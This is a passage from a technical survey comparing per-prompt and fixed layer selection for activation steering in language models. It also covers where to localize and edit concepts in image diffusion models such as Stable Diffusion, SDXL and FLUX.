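Gadgil and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 datasets of 1,000 two-option questions about behaviors such as narcissism or accepting a new goal. They steered the models at each layer with average-difference vectors and computed steerability separately for each question. Using each question's own best layer instead of the dataset's best fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. A question's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen, which has 40 layers.

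Tan and colleagues had found the best layer "remarkably consistent" across datasets in the same two models, and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. Both findings can be true, since the average over many questions can peak at the same layer in every dataset while the best layer for individual questions varies widely around it.

The gains of 55% and 86% overstate what anyone could achieve in practice, because they come from choosing each question's layer by its result on that same question. Suppose all 32 layers in Llama were equally good, with a true steerability of 1, and each measurement on a single question had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the 32 measurements would average about 1.62, an apparent gain of 62% even though the choice of layer made no difference. Random error barely affects the fixed layer's score, because the errors mostly cancel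 when averaged over hundreds of questions. Neighboring layers give similar results, so a real sweep has fewer than 32 independent measurements, but even ten would produce an apparent gain of 46%.

The error here comes more from the details of a question, such as its wording or the order of its options, than from the measuring. Running the same question twice gives nearly the same slope, but a layer that suits one phrasing may not suit another. Gadgil and colleagues also found that each question's second- and third-best layers beat the fixed layer. That doesn't rule out selection bias, because the third-best of 32 equally good layers would still look about 40% better.

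### Choosing the layer before seeing the result

A fairer test is to predict the layer from the prompt alone. Gadgil and colleagues used 40% of each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing. They labeled each training question with its best layer and dropped layers that were never best. They then used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each prompt into 3,072 numbers, and trained a small neural network to predict the layer from those numbers.

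They tried this with ordinary average-difference vectors and with Learn to Steer (L2S), a method that predicts a different vector for each prompt. The table gives average steerability on the test questions:

| Vector | Layer | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | Fixed | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Average difference | Predicted | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| L2S | Fixed | 2.098 | 1.888 |
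| L2S | Predicted | 2.363 | 2.071 |

With average-difference vectors, steering at the predicted layers gained 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the apparent gains. The predictor was only moderately accurate, which explains some of the shortfall, so the true potential probably lies between the two sets of figures. The held-out figures are the better guide for deciding whether to use the method.

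A follow-up experiment suggests that the best layer identified for each question was partly noise. The researchers relabeled each training question with whichever of its top two or three layers was most often best across the dataset. Predictions became more accurate, and steering improved.

Changing the vector helped more than changing the layer. L2S beat average-difference vectors by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen when both methods used a fixed layer.

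The predicted layers still outperformed the fixed layer when Gadgil and colleagues added instructions for or against the behavior to the system message or the user's prompt. With average-difference vectors, the gains ranged from 12% to 47%. This change was fairly mild, because the behaviors and the question format stayed the same.

The largest improvement came in Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. Steerability with average-difference vectors rose from 0.229 at the fixed layer to 0.985 at predicted layers, and the share of questions steered in the intended direction rose from 52% to 78%. The fixed layer's 52% was a weak baseline, so there was much more room for improvement.

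For longer answers, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of a good and a bad response from the dataset. On safety questions, using predicted layers raised steerability from −0.045 to 0.857 in Llama and from 5.044 to 5.982 in Qwen. The truthfulness results are harder to use because the paper prints the same average-difference scores for both models, probably by mistake. Fluency and coherence, as rated by another model, did not drop substantially in text generated at alpha = 1.

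### How pushes at several layers add up

A push at a later layer adds to whatever remains of an earlier one. If the layers in between pass them along unchanged, three identical pushes have the same effect as one push at three times the strength. For small pushes, the gain grows in proportion to the strength and the damage grows with its square, so the gain triples and the damage increases ninefold.

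Real steering vectors at neighboring layers often point in similar directions. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, compared the vectors at layers 13 to 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Three vectors of length 1 with that similarity add up to a vector of length 2.6. Steering three layers at alpha = 1 is therefore largely just stronger steering, so comparing it with one layer at alpha = 1 is a poor test of whether using more layers helps.

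The vectors also overlap because each one measures the whole difference accumulated up to its layer. For example, in a stream one number wide, examples without the behavior might average 0 at layer 10, and examples with it might average 2. If the next layer multiplies everything by 1.5, the averages at layer 11 are 0 and 3, so the two steering vectors are 2 and 3. Adding 2 to an example at 0 in layer 10 brings it to 3 at layer 11, which is the intended average. Adding the second vector as well brings it to 6, twice as far as intended.

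One remedy is to compute the vectors in order. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes Mean Activation Transport, which steers the inputs that need changing at one layer before computing the vector for the next. In the example, the steered inputs would already have a value of 3 at layer 11, so the remaining difference and the second push would both be zero.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a different kind of recomputation. In simultaneous steering, they computed all the vectors on the unsteered model and applied them in one run. In sequential steering, they chose one layer, steered it, ran all the examples through the steered model, and used the new activations to choose the next layer and compute its vector. Sequential steering doesn't remove the overlap, because it steers both classes of examples. In the example above, the averages at layer 11 would become 3 and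 6, and the vector would still be 3. Recomputing changes the vector only if steering the first layer shifts the two classes' averages by different amounts.

Recomputing, as sequential steering does, brought no consistent benefit. Across four selection rules, five models, and either two or three steered layers, sequential steering scored lower than simultaneous steering in 26 of 40 comparisons and averaged 0.4 points lower over all 40. It also requires another pass through the examples for each added layer. Adding layers did not reliably help either. With simultaneous steering, a second layer raised TopoSteer's score by almost nine points in Llama-3B but lowered it by four in Qwen-3B.

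Gadgil and colleagues also got mixed results. On multiple-choice questions, steering the top two predicted layers with average-difference vectors raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen, while adding a third layer slightly reduced it. With L2S vectors, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability in both models. Overshooting may be part of the explanation, because L2S tries to supply the whole difference for a prompt at each layer, but it can't be all of it, because the same vectors worked better at two or three layers on the longer responses. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which computes vectors for all layers together, also found that the benefit of steering every layer depended on the model.

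### Several behaviors at once

When each layer is steered toward a different trait, vectors computed on the unsteered model may no longer match their traits, because earlier pushes have shifted the activations. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, used the weights of linear probes as steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits. They trained each later probe on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations shifted by the earlier probes at random strengths. In Llama-3-8B, this produced higher trait scores at any given perplexity than chaining independently trained probes. The model's answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the experiment gives little information about longer text.

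The best layer might change while a model writes. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each trait again at every generated token. It uses the layer where the activations have recently moved closest to that trait's vector, relative to the other traits. SYNC had the highest steerability in 21 of 28 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant. However, it also steered the prompt at every layer, which the competing methods didn't do, so the advantage may not come from switching layers. Like TopoSteer and LayerNavigator, SYNC doesn't measure how later layers respond to the steering.

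*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) combined a layer chosen in advance with one chosen for each prompt. The combination separated high and low levels of personality traits better than either choice alone, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

### Choosing three layers for each prompt

Nelwan and Wicaksono studied one behavior at a time, using six sets of Yes-or-No persona questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B. For each test question, they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers and kept the best. They compared this search with a greedy method, in which they steered each layer alone and chose the three with the largest effects. This takes only 32 steered runs per question.

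Both methods require knowing the wanted answer, so neither can run in ordinary use. The researchers therefore trained a small network to rank the layers from an embedding of the prompt, using 200 labeled questions per task. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the wanted answer, averaged over the six tasks. It leaves out questions where that probability was already at least 99%.

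| How the three layers were chosen | Llama-3-8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Fixed, strongest on the test questions | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Predicted for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Greedy for each prompt | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive for each prompt | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Greedy selection came close to the exhaustive search, especially in Llama. Vectors at neighboring layers are so similar that one can often replace another, and special combinations matter little. In a third of the Llama cases and 61% of the Aya cases, the best set of three included one of the first three layers, where steering did almost nothing, so the result was in effect two layers and weaker steering overall.

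Nelwan and Wicaksono report that the predictor recovered 93% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. Those shares are of the total gain over the unsteered model, which includes gains that a fixed set also achieves. The predictor recovered about 73% of the search's additional gain over the strongest fixed set in Llama, but only 6% in Aya. This comparison slightly favors the fixed set because the researchers chose it using the test answers.

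Much of the advantage in Llama seems to depend on whether the wanted answer is Yes or No. The fixed set pushed many answers toward Yes, which helped when the wanted answer was Yes and hurt when it was No. The researchers also steered each question at the best layers for another question with the same wanted answer. This gained 29.0 points in Llama and 14.9 in Aya, almost as much as using the predicted layers. For these tasks, two fixed sets of layers and a classifier that recognizes the wanted answer might do nearly as well as fully ranking the layers for each prompt.

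A question's own layers still outperform borrowed ones by 1.8 to 9.8 points, depending on the task. Nelwan and Wicaksono take this gap as evidence that the best layers are specific to each input. But an exhaustive search chose each question's own layers, so borrowed layers couldn't have scored higher. The gap is better read as an upper limit on the question-specific gain, because it also includes selection bias.

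### More layers can ruin the text

Adding layers at full strength helped at first, then did harm. These are the average probabilities of the wanted answer in Llama over all test questions, including those the model already answered with near-certainty:

| Layers steered at alpha = 1 | Strongest fixed layers | Predicted for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| One | 85.3% | 87.0% |
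| Two | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Three | 81.9% | 94.2% |

When only one layer was steered, choosing it for each prompt scored just 1.7 points higher than using a fixed layer. With three layers, the gap grew to 12 points, partly because steering the fixed set began to spoil answers that had been right. Across both models and both strength settings, steering the strongest fixed layer corrected 140 answers and spoiled 12, while steering the strongest five corrected 228 and spoiled 249.

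Fluency suffered most in the task on the desire to create allies. The researchers asked the steered Llama model to explain its answers and measured the perplexity of the explanations. On questions with room to improve, steering at the strongest fixed layers raised average perplexity by 7 with two layers, 180 with three and 810 with four. This task produced 915 of the study's 942 severe failures, which were rare in the other tasks.

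Reducing the steering strength at each layer prevented most of the damage. When Nelwan and Wicaksono divided the strength, alpha, by the square root of the number of layers, perplexity in the same task rose by only 9 with three layers and 11 with four. In Llama, the average advantage of searching exhaustively for each prompt's layers over using the fixed set also shrank, from 8.4 points to 3.5.

Steering all 32 layers at once with alpha = 1 lowered the probability of the wanted answer by 12 to 32 points in Llama. Reducing alpha to about 0.18 per layer instead raised the probability by 9.2 points on average. Steering only the best fixed layer at full strength raised it by 7.7 points, with a smaller increase in perplexity. Neither all-layer setting had much effect in Aya.

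Their final method also limits the number of layers for each prompt. It adds layers in the predicted order and stops when adding another no longer moves the answer in the inferred direction. It steered 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. In the allies task, limiting the layers cut the average rise in perplexity from 45 to 20, but also cut the gain from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

### When adaptive choice is worth the trouble

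For a single behavior, steering every prompt at one layer chosen by a sweep is usually good enough if it already shifts most prompts in the intended direction. Predicting the best layer for each prompt would then typically add a modest improvement, and a better steering vector may add more. Using a single layer also avoids having to balance overlapping interventions at several layers.

Choosing layers separately for each prompt can help more when a fixed layer works for only about half the prompts, as in Qwen3-32B, or when an operator wants to steer several layers strongly. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Nelwan and Wicaksono's method beat TopoSteer by 6.3 points in Qwen-3B but scored 0.2 points lower in Llama-3B. TopoSteer had chosen poor layers in Qwen-3B, so an ordinary layer sweep might have achieved some of the same gain.

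The main burden is collecting labeled data. The layer predictor of Gadgil and colleagues needed 400 labeled questions for each behavior. Training it took less than a second for average-difference vectors, and using it added less than a second per prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono's method needs up to five short steered runs before it answers. Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't test whether a predictor trained on one behavior or model works on another.

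Once a sweep has measured every prompt at every layer, a researcher can test the benefit of choosing a layer for each prompt without any more steered runs. They can train a predictor on half of the prompts and compare its choices with the best fixed layer on the other half.

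## Does localization find the right place to edit in an image generator?

Causal tracing gave little help in choosing where to edit a particular fact in a language model. Tracing was more useful in the first comparable experiment on an image generator. Researchers traced visual concepts to one layer, and their edit worked there and at none of the other layers they tried. Newer image generators have no such layer, so researchers switched to a test that gives a few layers a different prompt from the rest.

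### Tracing a concept through Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", they added noise to the artist's name and restored one layer's clean activations at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted the layer as causal.

The researchers measured recovery by the CLIP score between the restored picture and the original prompt, because a picture has no single correct token whose probability they could use. They set a threshold for the score by having people look at pictures for ten prompts per attribute and mark the layers that restored the attribute. They then applied the threshold to 56 to 560 prompts for each of four attributes (objects, style, color and action). They left out viewpoints and counts because Stable Diffusion often gets those wrong even without noise.

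The causal layers differed by attribute and were scattered across the U-Net, with more in the up blocks than elsewhere. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, color or action. Restoring a ResNet block (a convolutional block with its own short skip connection) in the down blocks brought back objects. The paper calls the cross-attention layers causally unimportant, but it also reports that the one in the middle block was causal for actions.

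The result for the text encoder was much simpler. Of its 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer was causal, at the last token of the subject, for all four attributes.

### An edit that worked only where tracing pointed

Basu and colleagues then built an editing method for that layer, Diff-QuickFix. It changes the matrix W that produces the layer's output. To turn the robot R2D2 into a generic robot, the method takes the layer's internal vector k at the last token of "R2D2", and the output v that the same layer gives for "robot". It then finds the W that minimizes

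Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W'‖²,

where W' is the original matrix and i runs over the pairs of captions. The solution is

W = (λW' + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

With a single pair, the edited layer's output for k is an average of the old output and v, weighted by λ and ‖k‖² respectively. If ‖k‖² = 9 and λ = 1, the output moves 90% of the way to v. The output for an input at right angles to k doesn't change. The method needs no data beyond the captions.

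Basu and colleagues tried the edit at each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers, numbered 0 to 11. As tracing had predicted, the edit worked at layer 0, where it removed styles and objects and updated facts. At layers 1 to 11, the pictures stayed much like those from the unedited model.

This seems to contradict the results of Hase and colleagues on language models, but the editing methods differ. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, whereas Diff-QuickFix makes a layer produce the output it would have produced for another caption. This is close to what causal tracing does when it copies one layer's activations from another run, so Diff-QuickFix and tracing are much more likely to agree. A version of Diff-QuickFix that searched for the best value at each layer might also succeed at some of layers 1 to 11. Because tracing pointed to the same layer for every attribute,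 the experiment also couldn't show whether tracing can tell one concept's layer from another's, which it failed to do in GPT-J.

Diff-QuickFix worked well as an editing method. When it updated facts such as the identity of the US president, the CLIP score with the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the correct fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Scores for neighboring concepts, such as Monet after the removal of Van Gogh, hardly changed.

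### The single layer is missing in newer models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on more models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder, the encoder's first self-attention layer was again the only causal one. But they found no such layer in the text encoders of SDXL, a larger successor, or DeepFloyd IF, a Stability AI model that denoises pixels directly.

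The paper suggests that a single causal layer appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL combines two CLIP encoders, so restoring a layer in one may leave the other passing on the noise. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model in which every token can draw on tokens both before and after it, so information about a subject can spread across the whole prompt.

Tracing the U-Nets didn't provide a substitute. In SDXL, about 5% of the layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd, none had a strong effect. Many causal layers also contain nonlinear functions, so they can't be edited with a direct formula like the one in Diff-QuickFix.

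### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues therefore proposed LocoGen, which uses prompt swapping. Normally, every cross-attention layer in the U-Net receives the same text embedding. LocoGen gives m neighboring cross-attention layers the embedding of "a painting", while the rest still receive the embedding of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the house loses the Van Gogh style, those m layers control that style.

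LocoGen tries every window of m neighboring layers and averages the CLIP scores over many prompts. For styles and objects, it picks the window that lowers the score with the original prompt the most. For facts, it picks the one that raises the score with the new answer the most. Restricting the search to neighbors keeps it manageable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow about 12.1 million different sets of five but only 66 windows of five neighbors. The table gives the first layer of the best window:

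| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) |

The windows were two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and three to five wide in the other models. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, and the fine-tuning did not move the sites. In DeepFloyd the site depended on the individual prompt, so an average over many prompts would be a poor way to find it.

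A low CLIP score with the original prompt doesn't by itself prove that the selected layers control a style or object, because a swap that spoils the picture also lowers the score. To check, the researchers had five people compare 132 pairs of pictures from the four models other than DeepFloyd and rate, from 1 to 5, how far the attribute had changed. The paper reports that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts every rating above 1, including a 2 for a barely visible change.

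| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

Across all attributes, about 53% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The chosen layers controlled facts well but usually changed artistic style only partially. Raters saw no pictures from swaps at other layers, so the study confirms that the chosen layers have an effect but doesn't show how much better they are than the others.

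### Why tracing and swapping disagree about cross-attention

The cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion were mostly unimportant in tracing, but swapping the prompt in only two of them could remove a style. Both findings can be true because tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore the style, while swapping tests whether a few layers are needed to produce it. In tracing, the other cross-attention layers receive the noisy prompt, so the one restored layer has to bring the style back alone. In swapping, the other layers receive the full prompt, so the style disappears only if they can't produce it without the swapped layers.

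Suppose a style appears only when the cross-attention layers together add at least 2 units of it, and layers 8 and 9 add 1 unit each. Restoring either layer alone gives only 1 unit, so the style doesn't appear and tracing identifies neither layer as causal. Swapping the prompt in both layers reduces the total to 0, and the style disappears.

Tracing probably favored other kinds of layers because of what their activations contain. A ResNet block adds its result to its own input, so its output includes everything the main path carries at that point, while a cross-attention layer's output is only what that layer contributes. After the first few denoising steps of the clean run, the latent already shows the dog or the vase, so copying a block's activations also copies that partly finished picture.

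One experiment by Basu and colleagues supports this explanation. They restored a single ResNet block in the down blocks and replaced the whole caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The object still appeared, so the restored activations must already have carried it. This makes the block a good place to copy an object from one run to another, but the experiment doesn't show that the block's weights store what the object looks like.

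Swapping is the more relevant test for editing how a model responds to a name, because it changes the same input that the edit will later make the model interpret differently.

### From swapped prompts to edited weights

LocoEdit, the companion editing method, makes the swap permanent. A cross-attention layer computes its keys and values by multiplying the prompt's embeddings by two matrices. Let the rows of X be the embeddings of the last subject token in prompts with the concept, and the rows of X' be those in matching prompts without it. LocoEdit replaces each original matrix W' in the chosen layers with

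W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀX'W' + λW').

After the edit, these layers compute nearly the same keys and values for a prompt that mentions Van Gogh as they would for an ordinary painting. LocoEdit worked in OpenJourney, SDXL and both Stable Diffusion versions, but it removed styles less fully in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues measured damage with 320 ordinary prompts, such as ones describing everyday objects on a beach. On CLIP's 100-point scale, the unedited model scored 30.04. After a style edit, the score was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with Diff-QuickFix. The style result is more convincing because the two methods removed styles about equally well. LocoEdit changed objects less completely than Diff-QuickFix did, so it may have done slightly less damage there only because it made a smaller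 edit.

It is less clear whether one needs to find the layers at all. The paper reports that editing only the chosen layers works better than editing every cross-attention layer, but its evidence is a handful of example pictures for objects and facts. Zaleska and colleagues describe earlier work showing that closed-form edits across all cross-attention layers can also remove unwanted content and reduce bias. LocoGen may therefore improve on the simpler approach without being necessary for a successful edit.

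In DeepFloyd, finding the right layers wasn't sufficient either. Swapping the prompt at the sites that LocoGen found changed the pictures as intended, but LocoEdit at the same sites produced pictures that didn't match the prompt. The likely cause is that LocoEdit remaps only the last token of the subject, while a swap replaces the embeddings of all tokens. In CLIP, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the last subject token holds most of the information about the subject. In T5, the tokens after "Van Gogh", for example, also carry information about him, and LocoEdit doesn't change them. Remapping every token might remove too much of the rest of the prompt.

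### Three layers that control written words

The best measurements of what a localized change saves come from work on text in images. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which word appears on a sign or a book cover. They ran the model on a prompt with a different word and saved the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the prompt. They then ran the original prompt, substituting the saved keys and values in one layer at a time, and used text-recognition software to check which word appeared.

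The method can work on Stable Diffusion 3 because it saves the keys and values instead of swapping the prompt. That model's joint attention layers update the text along with the image, so later layers no longer receive the original text embedding.

Very few layers mattered:

| Model | Layers that control the word | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 (55 to 57) | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 (17) | 0.21% |
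| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 (10) | 0.23% |

These layers were also specialized. When the substitute prompt changed both the word and the scene, the picture showed the new word but kept the old scene.

Staniszewski and colleagues then varied how many layers they changed in SDXL. F1 measures how well the letters in the picture match the new word. SSIM measures how similar the edited picture is to the original, and is 1 when the two are identical.

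| Layers changed | F1 for the new word | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Changing three layers achieved 87% of the gain from changing all 70, with about a third of the loss in similarity. Some of that loss comes from the new word itself, which any successful edit has to introduce. F1 is low even when all 70 layers are changed because SDXL spells poorly.

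Fine-tuning gave more direct evidence that the location matters, and here localization did predict where training would work. The researchers trained SDXL to write better using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to chosen layers. Training the three located layers steadily improved the lettering and left the variety of the pictures almost unchanged. Training all the cross-attention layers helped faster at first, but the model later lost its variety and stopped following prompts, even with 200,000 training examples. The researchers also trained other sets of three neighboring layers, which tests whether training fewer layers is enough by itself. Those sets did much worse, and some ended up below the untrained model.

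They also used the located layers to keep offensive words out of pictures. In SDXL, giving a cleaned-up prompt to only these layers lowered the toxicity score of the lettering to 0.003, compared with 0.000 when the whole model received it. The localized change preserved more of the original picture, with an SSIM (structural similarity) of 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the full change.

According to the paper, staying close to the original picture matters even though the user never sees it, because swearing in the prompt also affects the rest of the scene. In pictures of a man holding an angry sign, cleaning up the whole prompt made his face look more neutral, while changing only the located layer in Stable Diffusion 3 kept his expression. That test used ten pictures for each of seven phrases.

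*Concept Guidance* (2026) corrects misspelled text and malformed hands without training, by amplifying the influence of layers specific to a concept.

### Diffusion transformers

Testing every window of layers is slow. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, instead score each block from ordinary runs and use prompt swapping only to check the result. Their score measures how much a word contributes to the image through attention. For text token j and image patch i, it is

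‖Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_o‖, summed over the attention heads,

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from the patch to the token, vⱼ is the token's value and W_o is the head's output matrix. A block scores high if the image attends to the word and the word's value is large. The method averages over patches, prompts and random seeds, then picks the K blocks with the highest scores.

In PixArt-α, a model with 28 blocks, this shortcut was compared with a search over every window of six neighboring blocks. Swapping the prompt in the six blocks with the highest scores reduced a measure of similarity to the artist's style by 0.070, while swapping it in the best window reduced it by 0.081. The shortcut was thus 86% as effective with about 1/28 of the computation. The best possible set of six blocks, neighboring or not, would do at least as well as the best window.

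How localized a concept was depended on the concept and the model. SANA concentrated its knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX.1, intervening on two of 57 blocks was enough to weaken copyrighted characters noticeably, but animals involved many more. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but Van Gogh's took around 12 blocks, over 40% of the model, so his style was barely localized. No fixed number of blocks, K, therefore suits every concept, and the method doesn't provide a way to choose K without generating images and measuring them.

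To remove a style from PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned five of its 28 blocks. Compared with tuning all 28, this removed the style about as well, preserved other styles and general picture quality better, ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. To teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, they tuned nine blocks and got better results than with all 28. They didn't report tuning the same number of other blocks for comparison, so some of the benefit may come simply from training fewer weights.

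A high score can also mean that a block matters for everything. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that even mild disturbances to the first block, which prepares the text, produced plausible pictures that no longer matched the prompt, and that later blocks could not repair the mismatch. Editing that block would risk affecting every prompt. Large activations can mislead too. In block 18 of FLUX.1, one patch had an extremely large activation for every seed and concept that Butt and colleagues inspected, but removing its contribution caused no visible change.

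### Localizing by resolution and position

Some newer generators draw a picture at very low resolution, then at increasingly higher resolutions, predicting each version from the coarser ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, found that choosing only which layers to intervene on works poorly in these models. They applied a score much like that of Zarei and colleagues to every combination of layer, resolution and image position, and intervened on the top 5%.

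They tested the removal of nudity on 4,703 prompts, and measured damage on ordinary captions:

| Infinity-8B | Detected nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| Neutral prompt at the top 5% | 55 | 52.42 | 28.03 |
| Fine-tuning at the top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| S-VARE, which tunes the full model | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |

Swapping in a neutral prompt removed more nudity than fine-tuning the same sites did, but it badly damaged ordinary pictures. The paper nevertheless describes the swap as leaving the rest of the scene intact. Fine-tuning at the chosen sites was only slightly better than S-VARE on all three measures. The larger benefit was efficiency, as restricting training to these sites cut training time by 82.9% and memory use by 38.5%.

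### Removing a concept or only its name

Most of these edits change how the model responds to a name, and the rest of the network may still draw what the name stood for. After Diff-QuickFix removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" could still produce it, because that prompt shares no words with "Van Gogh". After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in views of Paris. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the U-Net keeps the concept and that an optimized prompt might still bring it out. A low CLIP score on prompts containing the edited name therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

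One response is to edit a place that every prompt must pass through. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, replace the small layer that connects the text encoder to the image network in models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The replacement splits the text signal into separate features, and an operator can switch off the ones for an unwanted concept. The architecture determines where to edit, so the method needs no search. In FLUX.1 it removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods, and it resisted prompts designed to get around the removal. But the image network is unchanged, so it could presumably still draw the concept if the information reached it another way.

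Memorized training pictures are a harder case. *Finding DoRI* (2025) shows that text embeddings scattered widely across the embedding space can trigger the same memorized picture, and can do so through different activations. Methods that try to delete the picture by pruning weights also identify different weights as responsible, and they fail to remove memorized pictures without harming general quality. Fine-tuning against adversarial inputs, without assuming that the memory is stored in one place, removed the pictures more reliably.

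## Which part of an image generator is best to steer, and what does a poor choice cost?

For years, researchers mostly steered U-Nets at the bottleneck, the middle block where the image grid is smallest. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon et al., 2023) showed that simple additions there change a picture in interpretable ways. Others built on this, including several teams that wanted Stable Diffusion to draw a more even mix of people. Zaleska and colleagues object that these teams chose the middle block by rule of thumb. In comparisons from 2026, the bottleneck was a bad choice in one model and a rather good one in another.

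### A small model where the bottleneck did badly

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steered a small U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as frog and truck. The network takes no prompt, so without steering, the noise determines which class it generates. They learned one direction per class from labeled pictures and added it at a single block. They then used a separate classifier to check 256 pictures per class, a test on which guessing would score 10%.

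| Block steered | Grid | Pictures of the requested class |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (down) block | 8 × 8 | 97.9% |
| Bottleneck | 4 × 4 | 47.4% |
| Decoder (up) block | 8 × 8 | 95.4% |

Wang and colleagues give two explanations: the bottleneck has only 16 positions, which leaves little room for spatial detail, and the skip connections carry unedited features around it. The table fits either explanation, because the two good blocks have larger grids and also avoid the bypass.

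Dilution by the skip connections may not explain the bottleneck's low accuracy. The full method also corrects the noisiest steps directly in pixel space, and at its usual setting that correction alone produces the right class 62% of the time. If Wang and colleagues left it on during the block comparison, as their description implies, then adding a push at the bottleneck lowered accuracy, whereas a push that was only diluted would have left it at 62% or a little above. The push may have been too strong for that block. The method scales every push to the length of the activation it changes, but the same relative strength may not suit every block. The paper reports one accuracy per block and no picture quality, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

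They call their explanation "setting-dependent", and there are good reasons not to apply the result to larger models. SDXL Turbo's bottleneck has 256 positions rather than 16. The CIFAR-10 task also replaces the picture's whole subject, while most steering changes one attribute of a subject the prompt has already fixed. On 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, Wang and colleagues steered an encoder block with an 8-by-8 grid, the smallest in that network, and got the right class 75.8% of the time. Steering at a network's smallest grid can therefore work, at least in the encoder.

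The best evidence for steering the bottleneck, or middle block, comes from work on bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5. DiffLens, which adjusts sparse autoencoder features in that block, lowered Fairness Discrepancy (the distance from the wanted mix of people) from 0.564 to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, and it also improved FID. Zaleska and colleagues, who chose their layers with probes, reached 0.087 for gender and 0.133 for age. They did better than DiffLens on race, at 0.266 compared with 0.401, and their pictures matched the prompts slightly better. They copied the DiffLens figures from its paper, so small differences mean little, but the bottleneck is clearly usable in this model.

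### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

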